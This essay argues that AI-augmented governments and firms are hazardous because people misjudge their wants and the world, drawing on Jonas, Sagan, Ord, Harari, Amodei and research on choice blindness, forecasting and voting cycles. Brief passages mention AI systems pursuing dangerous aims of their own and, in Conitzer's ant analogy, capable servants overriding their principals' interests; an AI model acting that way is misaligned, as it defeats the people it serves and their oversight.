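# Human ignorance and the power of AI-augmented institutions

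## The argument and its premises

Governments, companies and armies make decisions that affect millions of people, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to reach those decisions, carry them out and persuade people to support them. The argument is that great power in organisations that use AI is especially hazardous, even if nobody in them means harm and the software works as intended. People often misjudge what they want and what their actions will cause. An organisation that acts on such misjudgements can do more damage the more power it has, and AI gives it more power. Much other writing on the dangers of AI concerns software that does not do what its makers intend, or criminals and dictators who use it to do harm.

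*The real AI nightmare*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Star, put the argument bluntly. Companies were spending heavily to make AI do only what humans want, and the piece argued that AI that does what humans want was the thing to fear. The worry is hard to assess in this short form because it rests on five premises, and a reader can accept only some of them.

### The five premises

1. People do not know well what they want.
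2. They do not know well how the world works.
3. Their institutions hold great power.
4. Beyond some point, power enlarges the harm of mistakes faster than it enlarges the means to correct them.
5. AI adds power faster than it adds understanding.

Premise 1 concerns ignorance of wants, which means not knowing what one would choose, enjoy or endorse, or having no settled answer to know. Premise 2 concerns ignorance of the world, which means not knowing what one's actions will cause. The two lead to different failures. Suppose a government dams a river to prevent floods, and the fishery downstream unexpectedly collapses. The planners were ignorant of the world. Now suppose the dam works as the engineers promised, but the families who voted to leave the valley for a new town find they would rather have kept the valley and the floods. They were ignorant of their wants, so the better hydrology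 that would have saved the fishery would not have prevented their mistake.

In premise 3, power means how much of the world an actor can change, how fast, and with how little consent from others. Speed and consent matter as much as reach. A parliament can change a great deal, but usually slowly and after many people have agreed, which gives people time to notice errors and a chance to object.

These three premises imply only that large institutions will make large mistakes. Such institutions may also have large means of repair, since a ministry that can close a thousand schools can often reopen them. Premise 4 makes large mistakes a special hazard. Let H(p) be the harm that a typical mistake does when an institution has power p, and R(p) the part of that harm that the institution or anyone else can undo. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that, above some level of power, H rises faster than R,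 so the remaining harm, H(p) − R(p), grows with p. If repair kept pace with harm, more power would bring larger mistakes but no more lasting harm, and the argument would not establish a special hazard. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to change, where R is close to zero.

Premise 5 makes this an argument about AI, because the other four could have been used in 1950. It claims that AI increases institutions' power faster than their understanding. AI adds to both, since a system that helps a ministry enforce a rule may also help it forecast the rule's effects. If the forecasts improved as quickly as the enforcement, premise 5 would be false. But the forecasts would have to cover what people want as well as events, and it is easy to imagine progress on events alone.

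### What counts as an AI-augmented institution

An AI-augmented institution is a government, company, army or other organisation that has people formally in charge and uses AI to decide, act or persuade. The Chinese government is an example. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that it had already deployed AI-based surveillance, including to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the west of the country. Officials set the policy, and AI lets them watch more people.

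Amodei's company, Anthropic, which develops AI models, is a commercial example. By the time of the essay, AI was writing much of its code, and Amodei said this was substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. He also said that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. People at Anthropic still choose what to build. But because the definition includes the word "formally", a firm would still be an AI-augmented institution if its people approved work faster than they could understand it.

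The definition excludes AI systems that are no longer under any human direction. It also describes a different problem from the one in Norbert Wiener's 1960 paper, in which a machine pursues a purpose its makers stated wrongly, although the two have much in common. The definition is neutral about motives. The repression of the Uyghurs is deliberate, so the Chinese case is an example of the kind of institution in question but not a clear case of harm done through ignorance.

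### Especially hazardous compared with what

"Especially" implies a comparison, and there are at least three possibilities. One could ask whether a powerful institution is more dangerous than a weak one whose staff understand just as little. One could also ask how much safer an equally powerful institution would be if its leaders knew what they wanted and what their actions would cause. Or one could ask whether ignorant power is worse than other dangers, above all malice.

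Invented numbers illustrate how the answers can differ. Suppose a weak institution does 1 unit of harm a year if it is well informed and 2 if it is ignorant, while a powerful one does 10 if well informed and 50 if ignorant. The powerful, ignorant institution then does 25 times as much harm as the weak, ignorant one and 5 times as much as the powerful, well-informed one. Ignorance adds 1 unit of harm a year if the institution is weak and 40 if it is powerful, so power and ignorance together add more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

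None of this settles whether ignorance or malice is the greater danger. Suppose a powerful institution does 200 units of harm under a malicious ruler and 50 under a merely ignorant one. Malice is four times as bad in each case, but if nine in ten powerful institutions have ignorant rulers and one has a malicious ruler, ignorance does 450 units of harm in total and malice does 200. Ranking the two dangers therefore requires knowing how common each is as well as how severe, and the five premises contain no information about how common malice is.

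The comparisons also suggest different remedies. More knowledge makes a powerful institution safer if the danger comes from ignorance, but it may make a malicious institution more dangerous by helping it achieve its aims. Limiting power helps in both cases, but it also prevents any good that power would have done.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that power has grown faster than wisdom is much older than current AI. The writers who developed it meant different things by wisdom, and most were not concerned with ignorance about what people want.

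The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people lacked, first of all, foresight. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), Jonas argued that predictive knowledge "falls behind the technical knowledge which nourishes our power to act". Older moral codes dealt with neighbours and near effects. Nobody blamed a person for the remote consequences of a well-considered act, because human power had a short reach and needed only short-range knowledge. The effects of modern technology, Jonas argued, spread across the planet, accumulate and cannot be reversed, and each round of change leaves the next actors in a situation for which experience has not prepared them.

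That is premise 2 and much of premise 4, though Jonas did not weigh the growth of harm against the growth of repair. He also accepted premise 3, since he had a collective actor in mind and addressed his new rules of conduct more to public policy than to private individuals. He returned to these themes in the first chapter of a later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*. A review of the book, *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, attributes to him the bolder claim that the power to act grows exponentially while the power to anticipate tends to shrink. The argument about AI does not require the power to anticipate to shrink, because understanding may grow every year and still fall further behind the power to act.

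Jonas came near premise 1 too. His example was life extension, which would partly grant humanity's oldest wish but might prove harmful, since a world without death would also have to be a world without births. He described modern people as combining "greatest capacity with knowing least what for". But he thought the problem was that science had eroded the grounds for calling anything good. This differs from not knowing what we want, because a person can know exactly what he wants and still doubt that anything justifies wanting it. Jonas doesn't discuss AI in the essay, so premise 5 is missing. He advised people who cannot foresee the results of their actions to show restraint, which he called second best to wisdom.

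In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Cosmic Search*, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that humanity was passing through a "technological adolescence", an image that later writers adopted. He wrote that a single radio message from another civilisation would show that a species can survive this stage. Sagan later supported the image with two examples of technologies that people used or stockpiled for roughly four decades before they understood their global effects. Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s, but as Sagan recounted in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), nobody discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not understand the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983.

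These delays are good evidence for premise 2 but fit less well with premises 4 and 5. A worldwide ban on producing CFCs was coming into effect fifteen years after the ozone discovery, so the means of correction did work, though late. Sagan held that dangerous technologies and the ways of getting round them both come from science and were "racing neck and neck", so he did not think that understanding was losing. His account also does not rely on premise 1, since people did not have to examine their desires to know that they didn't want a hole in the ozone layer.

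In his talk *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord credited Sagan with the thought that humanity became powerful more quickly than it became wise. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) treats that gap as the source of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's whole long-term potential. It opens with the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships were dropping depth charges around the submarine as warning shots. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, whose consent he needed, agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov,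 who refused.

The captain lacked one fact about the world, and he had a weapon comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. The story fits premises 2 and 3 closely. It also supports premise 4 in its most extreme form because, as Ord stressed, existential catastrophes leave no chance to learn by trial and error. Ord also claimed something like premise 5, that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all" while power has soared, though he meant technology in general, with AI as one of several emerging risks. He left out premise 1. By wisdom he meant maturity, coordination and foresight, and in the talk he likened humanity to an adolescent who gambles the rest of a life on the next few hours, but even a reckless adolescent usually wants to live longer than that.

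Ignorance of wants is central to the work of the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In the afterword to *Sapiens*, his history of humankind, he describes people as self-made gods who are as discontented as ever, unsure of their goals and accountable to no one. He ends by asking whether anything could be more dangerous than "dissatisfied and irresponsible gods who don't know what they want". This rhetorical question combines premises 1 and 3 without much argument. He added premise 2 in a talk on his next book, a talk the Carnegie Council published as *Homo Deus* (2017). He said that humans gained control of the natural world without understanding it and destabilised it largely through ignorance. He added that they know very little about the human mind, which they may soon be able to alter in the same way.

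Harari later changed his explanation of the misuse of power. He still held that all the information people have gathered has not told them what to aspire to, but in *Nexus* (2024) he denied that individual psychology explains the misuse. He argued that people gain power by cooperating in large networks, which are often held together by fictions, so wise and kind individuals who receive bad information will still decide badly. If he is right, premises 1 and 2 can be true of an institution even when they are false of most people who work in it, and teaching individuals to know themselves better would do little good. He also rejected the assumption that more information leads by itself to truth and wisdom, which removes one easy reply to premise 5 but does not establish the premise. Neither the afterword nor the talk addresses whether power makes mistakes harder to correct, as premise 4 requires.

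Amodei took his title and opening scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Kahn (2026) reported that the 20,000-word essay was widely discussed on social media. Amodei wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that he found it deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield it. This restates premise 3 with an added forecast, and his doubt leans towards premise 5.

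An immature institution may be rash, or too greedy to hold back, and still know exactly what it wants, so doubting the maturity of institutions is different from saying that people do not know what they want. The trap that Amodei described is of this sort, because AI is so valuable that governments and companies can hardly bring themselves to restrain it. Two of his five classes of risk concern misuse, by people who want to cause destruction or by rulers and firms that want to seize power, and these people know their goals. The other three are AI systems that act on dangerous aims of their own, economic disruption, and a residual class of indirect effects. People's ignorance of what they want appears mainly in that last class, where he imagined them drifting, through ordinary business and nominally voluntary deals, into dependence on AI that guides their every move and leaves them a "good"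 life without freedom or pride in what they have done. He did not develop the point into a general claim about human wants.

Amodei said more about premise 4. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, as Arkhipov did. AI could remove that check. In the terms used here, it would give autocrats more power by reducing their need for consent. Amodei feared that a handful of people might operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, and that AI-assisted repression might become extremely hard to reform or overthrow. His examples mostly involve malice, but removing the check would also remove protection against mistaken orders. In response to premise 5, he hoped that people could use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent the problems that AI brings, though he said nothing guarantees this.

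## How people can fail to know what they want

Premise 1 holds that people do not know well what they want, which could be true in several ways. The families in the earlier example, who voted to leave their valley and then wished they had stayed, may have been wrong about why the new town appealed to them. They may have expected to feel happier there than they did. They may have had no view until an official asked them, so that a different question would have produced a different vote. Perhaps nobody could have ranked the valley and the town, because each was good in its own way. Or the move may have changed what the families cared about, so that they judged the town by standards they did not have when they voted.

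Better information before the vote would have helped with only some of these failures. This matters for premise 5, because information is what AI supplies most readily.

### Misreading one's own reasons

A person misreads her reasons when she acts on a preference but is wrong about what caused it. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because shoppers wait to choose until they have seen everything. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

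Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by applying common theories about cause and effect, not by observing their own minds at work. Another of their experiments supports this. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported.

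The two psychologists admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The stocking study is also better evidence about reasons than about wants. The shoppers knew they wanted good stockings but missed a cause of their choice between identical pairs. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-reading of the case, argues that sceptics draw their conclusions from it because they misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal.

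Nisbett and Wilson could detect mistakes only by comparing groups. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to detect them in individuals. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give back the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% when the researchers counted everything said afterwards. Their explanations for choices they had not made were as confident and detailed as those for their real choices, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson,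 Hall and colleagues, 2006) linked it to Nisbett and Wilson's article, which was much cited but had no experimental programme to continue its work.

Which of two strangers a person finds prettier matters little, so the Lund group moved on to opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed two of the moral views that people had just marked on a survey, and 69% missed at least one reversal. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked volunteers during Sweden's 2010 election campaign how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 of the volunteers, the experimenter secretly moved about seven answers to the other side of the scale. When asked to defend the altered answers, people corrected only 22% of them. Then 92% accepted a total score that placed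 them in the opposing camp, and their voting intentions moved towards that score by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was under 2 points among 47 people whose answers the experimenters had not changed (r = 0.35, a medium-sized effect).

In Argentina, altering people's answers did not shift their votes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study before the 2015 presidential election with 56 people in Buenos Aires and 3,106 online. Participants missed 60% of the altered answers face to face and 55% online. But nobody in the street who had named a candidate switched, and online 5% switched, against 3.9% in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Some said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback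 made US voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment. The Argentine voters seem to have had a firm preference for a candidate, but less firm opinions on the issues that supposedly supported it. Some of the Swedish voters lacked even a firm preference.

People may also notice more than they let on. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) ran the test on a computer while measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps. After learning of the trick, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and their pupils had widened at unreported swaps too. Ten participants had reported nothing during the experiment, and nine of them explained that they thought the swaps were part of it. The result was weaker when 23 other people judged faces, as in the original experiment. They later identified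 only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that people do know what drives their choices. Participants chose 100 times between two homes or two films, each described by nine features, and then said how much weight they had put on each feature. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other people,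 who saw the same choices and earned bonuses for accuracy, guessed the weights less well, so the choosers were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. The studies covered 1,144 people, including these observers. The task made introspection easier, though, because the screen listed every feature that could matter and the researchers had told the choosers from the start to pay attention to how they decided.

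People can correct most mistakes about their own reasons with more information, but they can't always get it by introspection. A shop that records which pair people pick can show a customer that she tends to pick the one on the right, and she can then allow for it. These mistakes do the most damage when someone else acts on the reasons people give. If a ministry asks parents why they chose a school and then builds more schools with the features they name, it may be copying features that didn't affect their choice.

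### Mispredicting one's feelings

A woman can know exactly why she wants a promotion and still be wrong about how happy it will make her. Predicting how one will feel about a future event is called affective forecasting, and much of the research on it comes from Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. They and others found that people overestimate how strongly events such as a break-up, being denied tenure or an election defeat will affect them, and they called this the impact bias.

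*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes two reasons, identified by research, why people mispredict how an event will make them feel. The first is that they focus on the event and forget everything else that will occupy them. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. When researchers had fans first consider what else they would be doing that week, the error shrank but did not disappear. The second reason is that people underestimate how quickly they adjust.

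Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that psychologists had inflated the bias by how they worded their questions. A typical study tells people to imagine that a candidate has won and asks how happy they will feel in general. After the election, it asks how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the election. People may think the first question is about how they will feel when they think of the result, in which case their two answers are about different things. The researchers tested this on US students before and after Barack Obama's victory in 2008, using the 394 who preferred one of the candidates. Students accurately predicted their feelings about the result. They overestimated the election's effect only when they were asked to predict their general happiness and later to report it with no mention of the election.

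Levine and colleagues also pooled earlier studies. In seven studies that had asked people how they felt about the event itself straight after it happened, they found practically no overestimate. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert accused them of leaving out contrary studies and miscoding others. When Wilson and Gilbert recoded this group of studies, they found an overestimate of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.35 without the most contested studies. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues replied that even after they dropped the studies Wilson and Gilbert wanted to exclude, people were worst at predicting their general feelings after a delay.

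People can predict their first reaction fairly well and still not foresee how quickly it will fade. In one experiment, 94 people read a summary of a news story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their average prediction was 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Others read the article, and those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.3, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered a few questions about the writing averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9.

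Neither side denies that people overestimate how much an event will affect their lives as a whole, which is the forecast that matters to someone deciding whether to leave a valley. The narrower skill that Levine's group defended also matters, because people pay for concerts and holidays partly for the pleasure of experiencing and remembering them.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group to do so. Users typically asked for substantial sums, yet those who left reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed. They spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and they knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook less than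 the others and asked for less money to stay away longer, though they still wanted to be paid.

The price they first asked was therefore a poor guide to how they would feel after leaving. They had not necessarily misjudged what they wanted, because some may have wanted the news, or wanted to be easy to reach, even if it made them slightly less happy. The price may also have reflected the loss of contact with friends who stayed, which a person who leaves alone would face. But its fall after a month away suggests that at least some had learned something about their own lives.

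The right kind of information helps people predict what they will enjoy. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) describes an experiment in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date with a particular man. Women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him predicted better than women who had seen his profile and photograph. Most of them still believed the profile would be the better guide. People use a description to imagine a future experience, which is where the error starts. A report from someone who has had the experience lets them skip that step, but such reports exist only for things somebody has already tried.

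### Preferences formed while being asked

In the cases so far, the person was wrong about what she wanted or would feel. Sometimes there is no fact about what a person wants until someone asks, and the way they ask helps create the answer. The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one.

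In a hypothetical example, a woman chooses a safe bet, with a 90% chance of $10, over a long shot, with a 20% chance of $50. But when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $8 for the safe bet and $12 for the long shot, which reverses her ranking. If she acts on all of these answers, a trader can sell her the long shot for $12, swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for $8. She then has neither bet and is $4 poorer.

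Slovic's explanation was that people who set a price start from the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, while people who choose between bets give more weight to the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it instead.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, makes the more radical claim that people know roughly how goods compare but have little idea what any of them is worth to them, so an irrelevant number can set the overall level of the prices they will pay. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would pay it for items such as a bottle of wine or a computer keyboard. Then they stated the most they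 would pay. Students with high digits offered more, but each student's prices were still sensible relative to one another, with better wine priced above ordinary wine.

This claim has replicated less well than the preference reversals. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found that such numbers had very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a payment for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect. A Swedish replication found an effect on the prices of goods, though it was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Arbitrary numbers probably sway people somewhat in some settings, but the evidence does not show that most prices are arbitrary.

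Showing the woman the trader's trick might end her preference reversal, but more information about the bets would not, since she already knows the odds and the prizes. When experimenters used people's reversals to take their money, people soon made their answers consistent. But she could become consistent by changing either her choice or her prices, and her earlier answers don't show which was the mistake. An official who wants to know how much citizens value a park has the same problem, because asking them to put a price on it can lead to the opposite decision from asking them to choose between it and a car park.

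### Options that cannot be ranked

Someone may have stable preferences and all the facts and still be unable to rank two options. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. For example, a woman who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist judges neither career better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better than the musical one. But even with the raise, she reasonably still judges neither better, so the original careers were not equally good.

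Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepted that argument but denied that such options are beyond comparison. She compared the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a small improvement to one would not change that. She then imagined a very bad sculptor, plainly less creative than Mozart, who improves in small steps until he equals Michelangelo. Chang argued that no small step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, she concluded that they stand in a fourth relation, which she called parity.

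One reply to both arguments is that the woman may not know which career is better, in which case a better-informed person could tell her. John Broome has argued that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so in a middle range of cases there is no sharp answer about which option is better. If Broome or either of the original arguments is right, there is no hidden ranking for research to uncover, and learning more about law and music would not settle the question.

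If Raz or Chang is right, she is making no mistake. She is ignorant of what she wants only in the sense that there is no settled answer for her to know. Chang thinks she can still choose well by committing herself to one career, which gives her a new reason to prefer it. This approach suits a person choosing her own life better than an official choosing for others, because they may not share the official's commitment. Raz also argued that some goods, such as friendship, consist partly in people's refusal to price them, so a planner who puts friendship and money on one scale misdescribes friendship.

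### Wants that the choice itself would change

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual method of imagining each outcome and picking the best fails for some decisions. In one of her examples, a painless bite would turn you into a vampire for ever. All your friends have accepted and tell you it is wonderful, but you cannot know what being a vampire is like until you become one. Becoming one would also change what you care about, so your friends' enthusiasm may reflect only the preferences they gained by becoming vampires. Paul thinks that having a first child is a real choice of this sort.

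More information can help with only one of the two difficulties. You could learn from many vampires' reports how satisfied new vampires tend to be, even if you could not picture the life, but not whether to judge it by your current standards or by those you would have as a vampire. In an invented example, a person rates human life at 8 and vampire life at 2 today, but would rate them at 1 and 9 as a vampire. If she gives her future ratings a weight w between 0 and 1, and her current ratings the remaining weight, becoming a vampire scores 2 + 7w and staying human scores 8 − 7w. Becoming a vampire scores higher if w is greater than about 0.43. Perfect knowledge of both lives would give her all four ratings but would not determine w.

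Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), accepts that a chooser has to weigh her present values against her future ones, but argues that she can do so rationally. Paul herself suggests that people may choose such an experience to discover who they will become. Neither proposal gives a person a way to look up w.

Circumstances can change what people want without anybody choosing the change. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People with few options may stop wanting what they cannot have, through a process they neither notice nor control. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to live with limits, which can be wise. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply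 of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their condition until they learned from a government programme that they could expect better. They then began to ask the local authorities for clean water and electricity.

In that case, the women's wants changed largely because they learned that another life was possible. Their later wants were not necessarily their true ones just because they came later, since a programme that taught people to be content with less would also change what they wanted. Nussbaum's answer was to judge by a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, whatever people say they want. Her critics object that this lets outsiders overrule the people concerned, including those who have good reasons for the lives they lead.

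Adaptation also weakens a natural check on powerful institutions, which is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad of what was done. If an institution can change what people want, they may be content with almost anything it does, so their contentment would be weak evidence that it chose well.

### Wanting without the concepts

Nussbaum's villagers had never had a reliable supply of clean water, but they could understand what it was once someone told them about it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans serving ants, which could not understand what they lacked even if someone told them. He supposes that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. The ants stand for people giving instructions to a far more intelligent AI.

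Conitzer tells the story through seven short memoirs by the human servants. In the first, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, services that ants can appreciate. Then a disease kills many of the ants. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant could have asked them to, and they carry on building bridges. In later versions they are free to learn, and they identify a fungus. When they may only give the ants information, they find infection impossible to explain. When they may act only in ways that ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from its colony but cannot use an antifungal. The ants cannot want the treatment that would help them most, because they have no concepts with which to describe it.

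Giving the servants more freedom causes other problems. In one memoir, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm the animals and release them beside the colonies. In another, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, while the ants never learn of other planets where they might have liked to live. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants who could understand the options would no longer be ants as we know them. Paul's problem arises here too, and it is harder because the ants cannot make the change and report back.

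The analogy may overstate the human predicament, because people have language and culture and learn from one another over generations. Londoners of the 1840s who blamed cholera on foul air could not have asked for a water supply free of a particular microbe, but their grandchildren could. Conitzer grants that with enough time and help people might come to understand everything important, but he sees no reason to be confident of it and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century of work. The London case is probably the closer comparison for the options that institutions face today, though people may acquire the missing concept only after the decision has been made. Proposals to have machines infer what people want from their behaviour face the same obstacle, since nobody's behaviour expresses a preference about something they cannot conceive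 of.

### Whether knowing one's basic wants is enough

A sceptic can accept most of this evidence and deny that it matters. People already know that they would rather be healthy than sick, safe than in danger, and free than locked up. On this view, institutions do great harm when they neglect these wants, and ignorance about stockings, faces or the price of wine is irrelevant.

The objection has a good deal of truth in it. Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues knew fairly well which features of a home mattered to them, and Nussbaum's villagers recognised that they wanted clean water once it seemed possible. Even the ants would have gained from a servant who understood only that they wanted to live, provided it was free to use the antifungal. Knowledge of basic wants is also enough to settle any decision in which one option is worse in every basic respect. It rules out poisoning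 a river to save a trivial sum or starting a nuclear war by accident. Many of the worst things institutions have done fall into this class, and people could condemn them without a theory of preference.

Knowing our basic wants settles much less when those wants conflict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials score three policies out of ten for health, safety and freedom. Policy A scores 7, 7 and 7, policy B scores 5, 6 and 4, and policy C scores 9, 8 and 3. Everyone who wants all three goods should prefer A to B, but the choice between A and C depends on how much weight each good gets. If the three count equally, A wins by 21 to 20. If health counts double, C wins by 29 to 28. People can know that they want health, safety and freedom without knowing whether health should count double, and judgements of this kind seem to shift with how the question is asked. One statement in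 the Swedish election study concerned a law that let the government monitor emails and telephone calls if it suspected a foreign threat, which trades privacy for safety. Others dealt with time limits on healthcare benefits and the level of unemployment pay.

People who all want better health can still misjudge which conditions are most important to treat. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* argues that people undervalue relief from conditions that are hard to imagine and that sufferers do not get used to, and names mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely examples. If so, a health ministry that faithfully followed public opinion would spend too little on depression and too much on conditions to which patients adapt. Better data on how patients feel would correct this error, so this is one of the more hopeful cases.

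Knowing their basic wants also gives people little guidance once those wants are met. A poor town with no clinic can easily decide how to spend its one budget. A rich government might be able to lengthen lives by decades, watch every street, or change what children grow up to care about. Such options can satisfy some basic wants while working against others, and a few would change the wants themselves. The more an institution can do, the more of its decisions are likely to involve options like these.

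## How an institution can fail to know what it wants

Even if every member of a government knew which policy she preferred, the government itself might have no preference. An institution has no feelings, so saying that it wants something can only mean that its decision procedures favour one option over the others. These procedures can contradict one another, and can commit the institution to an aim that nobody in it holds.

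### Three ministers and a river

Suppose three ministers must protect a valley from floods. They can dam the river (policy A), build walls along its banks (policy B) or move the families out (policy C). The energy minister wants the dam's electricity and thinks moving people costs far too much. The fisheries minister prefers walls, but would rather move the families than see a dam ruin the fishery. The housing minister wants to move everyone to a new town and does not trust walls.

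| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | A (dam) | B (walls) | C (moving) |
| Fisheries | B (walls) | C (moving) | A (dam) |
| Housing | C (moving) | A (dam) | B (walls) |

The ministers vote on two policies at a time. The dam beats the walls by 2 to 1, because the energy and housing ministers prefer it. The walls beat moving by 2 to 1, because the energy and fisheries ministers prefer them. A person who preferred the dam to the walls and the walls to moving would also prefer the dam to moving. But the fisheries and housing ministers prefer moving to the dam, so moving wins that vote by 2 to 1. Whatever the cabinet chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

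Whoever sets the order of votes can pick the result. If the cabinet first chooses between the dam and the walls, the dam wins and then loses to moving. If it starts with the walls and moving, the walls win and then lose to the dam. If it starts with the dam and moving, moving wins and then loses to the walls. A chair who wants the dam only has to keep it back until the last vote. When the dam and the walls come first, the energy minister could prevent moving, the option she likes least, by voting for the walls, which would then beat it. Even if all the ministers vote with such foresight, the order still determines the result, and the chair just needs a different order.

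The cycle arises because the ministers judge by different standards. Suppose instead that every minister cared only about cost, with the walls the cheapest policy and moving the most expensive. Each would have a favourite level of spending and like a policy less the further its cost was from that level, a pattern economists call single-peaked. The fisheries minister would rank the walls first, the dam second and moving last, and the dam would beat both alternatives. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same scale, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top.

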